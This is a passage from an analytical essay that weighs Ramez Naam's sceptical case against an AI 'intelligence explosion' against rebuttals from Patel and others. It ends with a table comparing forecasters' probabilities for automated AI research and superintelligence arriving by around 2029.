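### Ramez Naam's case against an explosion

The best-known sceptical use of these numbers is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a late-September essay by the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026). Building on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

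If the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, its strength is now 0.1 to 0.2. That is possible, but only on a low reading of the evidence. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers the survey figure to 0.19, and the bottom of METR's range is about the same. Taken at face value, the survey figure implies that the loop needs to become only 1.8 times stronger, and METR's best guess implies 2.5 times.

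Naam supports the estimate with several other arguments.

According to Smith, Naam concludes from OpenAI's data that AI automates only short pieces of research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument from software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and hand over to AI.

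The pieces are getting longer, however. Chan and colleagues write that by September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. Narayanan's example is good evidence that people were still essential in 2026, but weaker evidence of what will happen as AI takes over more of the work between tasks.

**Each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last.** METR's agent improved quickly and then suddenly plateaued, which fits this claim. But that test gave one model more money, and a more capable model may behave differently. Automation can even bring increasing returns. The remaining human work limits the speed-up to 2-fold when AI does 50% of the work and 2.5-fold when it does 60%, but to 10-fold at 90% and 20-fold at 95%. A company may therefore see modest benefits for years and large ones when automation is nearly complete.

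**Steady progress takes exponentially more resources, because ideas get harder to find.** The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This is true, but, as with computer chips, it shows only that β is above zero, not that r is below 1. The loop still works if better software supplies the growing effort through more and better AI researchers. Naam's argument is stronger if the growing resource has to be chips, which depends on the unresolved dispute over experiments.

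Naam adds that better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. That would be true of any loop with a strength of 1 or less, so he is restating his conclusion, not giving separate evidence for it.

METR's findings on Anthropic have weakened the view that there is no sign of acceleration, which was reasonable in September. Smith reports that even Garicano and Imas, who doubt that an explosion is near, find that AI progress has sped up. Naam could still point to Google DeepMind's steady internal index and to the smaller speed-up that METR found when it included models from all developers.

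**Real research is harder than benchmarks.** Salvaggio describes an experiment that supports Naam on this point. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents were competent engineers, but they ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that AI research has plenty of measures a program can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that narrow skill at AI research would produce AI with broad abilities, because good learning methods tend to work widely. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

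Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. Patel's examples only partly answer this objection. Prediction error has guided pretraining well for years, but a company needs other measures for long, open-ended work. The agents in Salvaggio's example failed at judging their own progress on such work.

In a follow-up essay, Naam argued, much as Lambert does, that large groups of agents achieve less than many people believe.

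### What forecasters expect

Forecasters often seem further apart than they are, because their probabilities refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI exists by the end of 2028 that could build its own successor | 60% |
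| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | over 50% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government arrives within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

The figures from METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, are medians reported by Cunningham and colleagues. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events. Effective compute includes chips as well as software, so a surge in chip purchases could cause the forecast event without any feedback from AI. A one-time tripling would also count, even if progress then slowed. The forecasts predate nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up research.

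Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how fast it will progress. In October 2026, he wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that we are evidently "in the early stages of the singularity", but he did not attach a probability or measurable event to this claim. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has access to evidence that others lack, but he also has a stake in the subject.

Christiano's figure comes from Patel's summary of an interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. It is the most extreme forecast in the table because it allows only a year for both automating research and whatever follows.

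Patel gives dates rather than a probability. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, but by autumn 2026 it had taken just 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas a company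 mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models. He thinks much of AI research consists of patiently trying combinations of known ideas, which AI now does very well.

This is a good argument that AI will soon automate much of AI research, but a weaker one that progress will then keep accelerating. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, while checking a new training method may take a large training run. Solving more problems also wouldn't show how quickly improvements to AI software become harder to find.

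Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed this point in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, named the software-only explosion as their main disagreement. As he describes it, real-world data is roughly fixed too, and the loop improves AI by many orders of magnitude before it dies out. It might fit ten years of progress into six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he does not think the evidence justifies a higher estimate.

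Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to then speed up, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. His forecast depends mostly on the next two or three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his 20% is the early end of a wide range of dates.

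Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the simulations don't settle the disagreement because they give no date and leave out compute shortages. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either figure is high enough to call for a serious plan.
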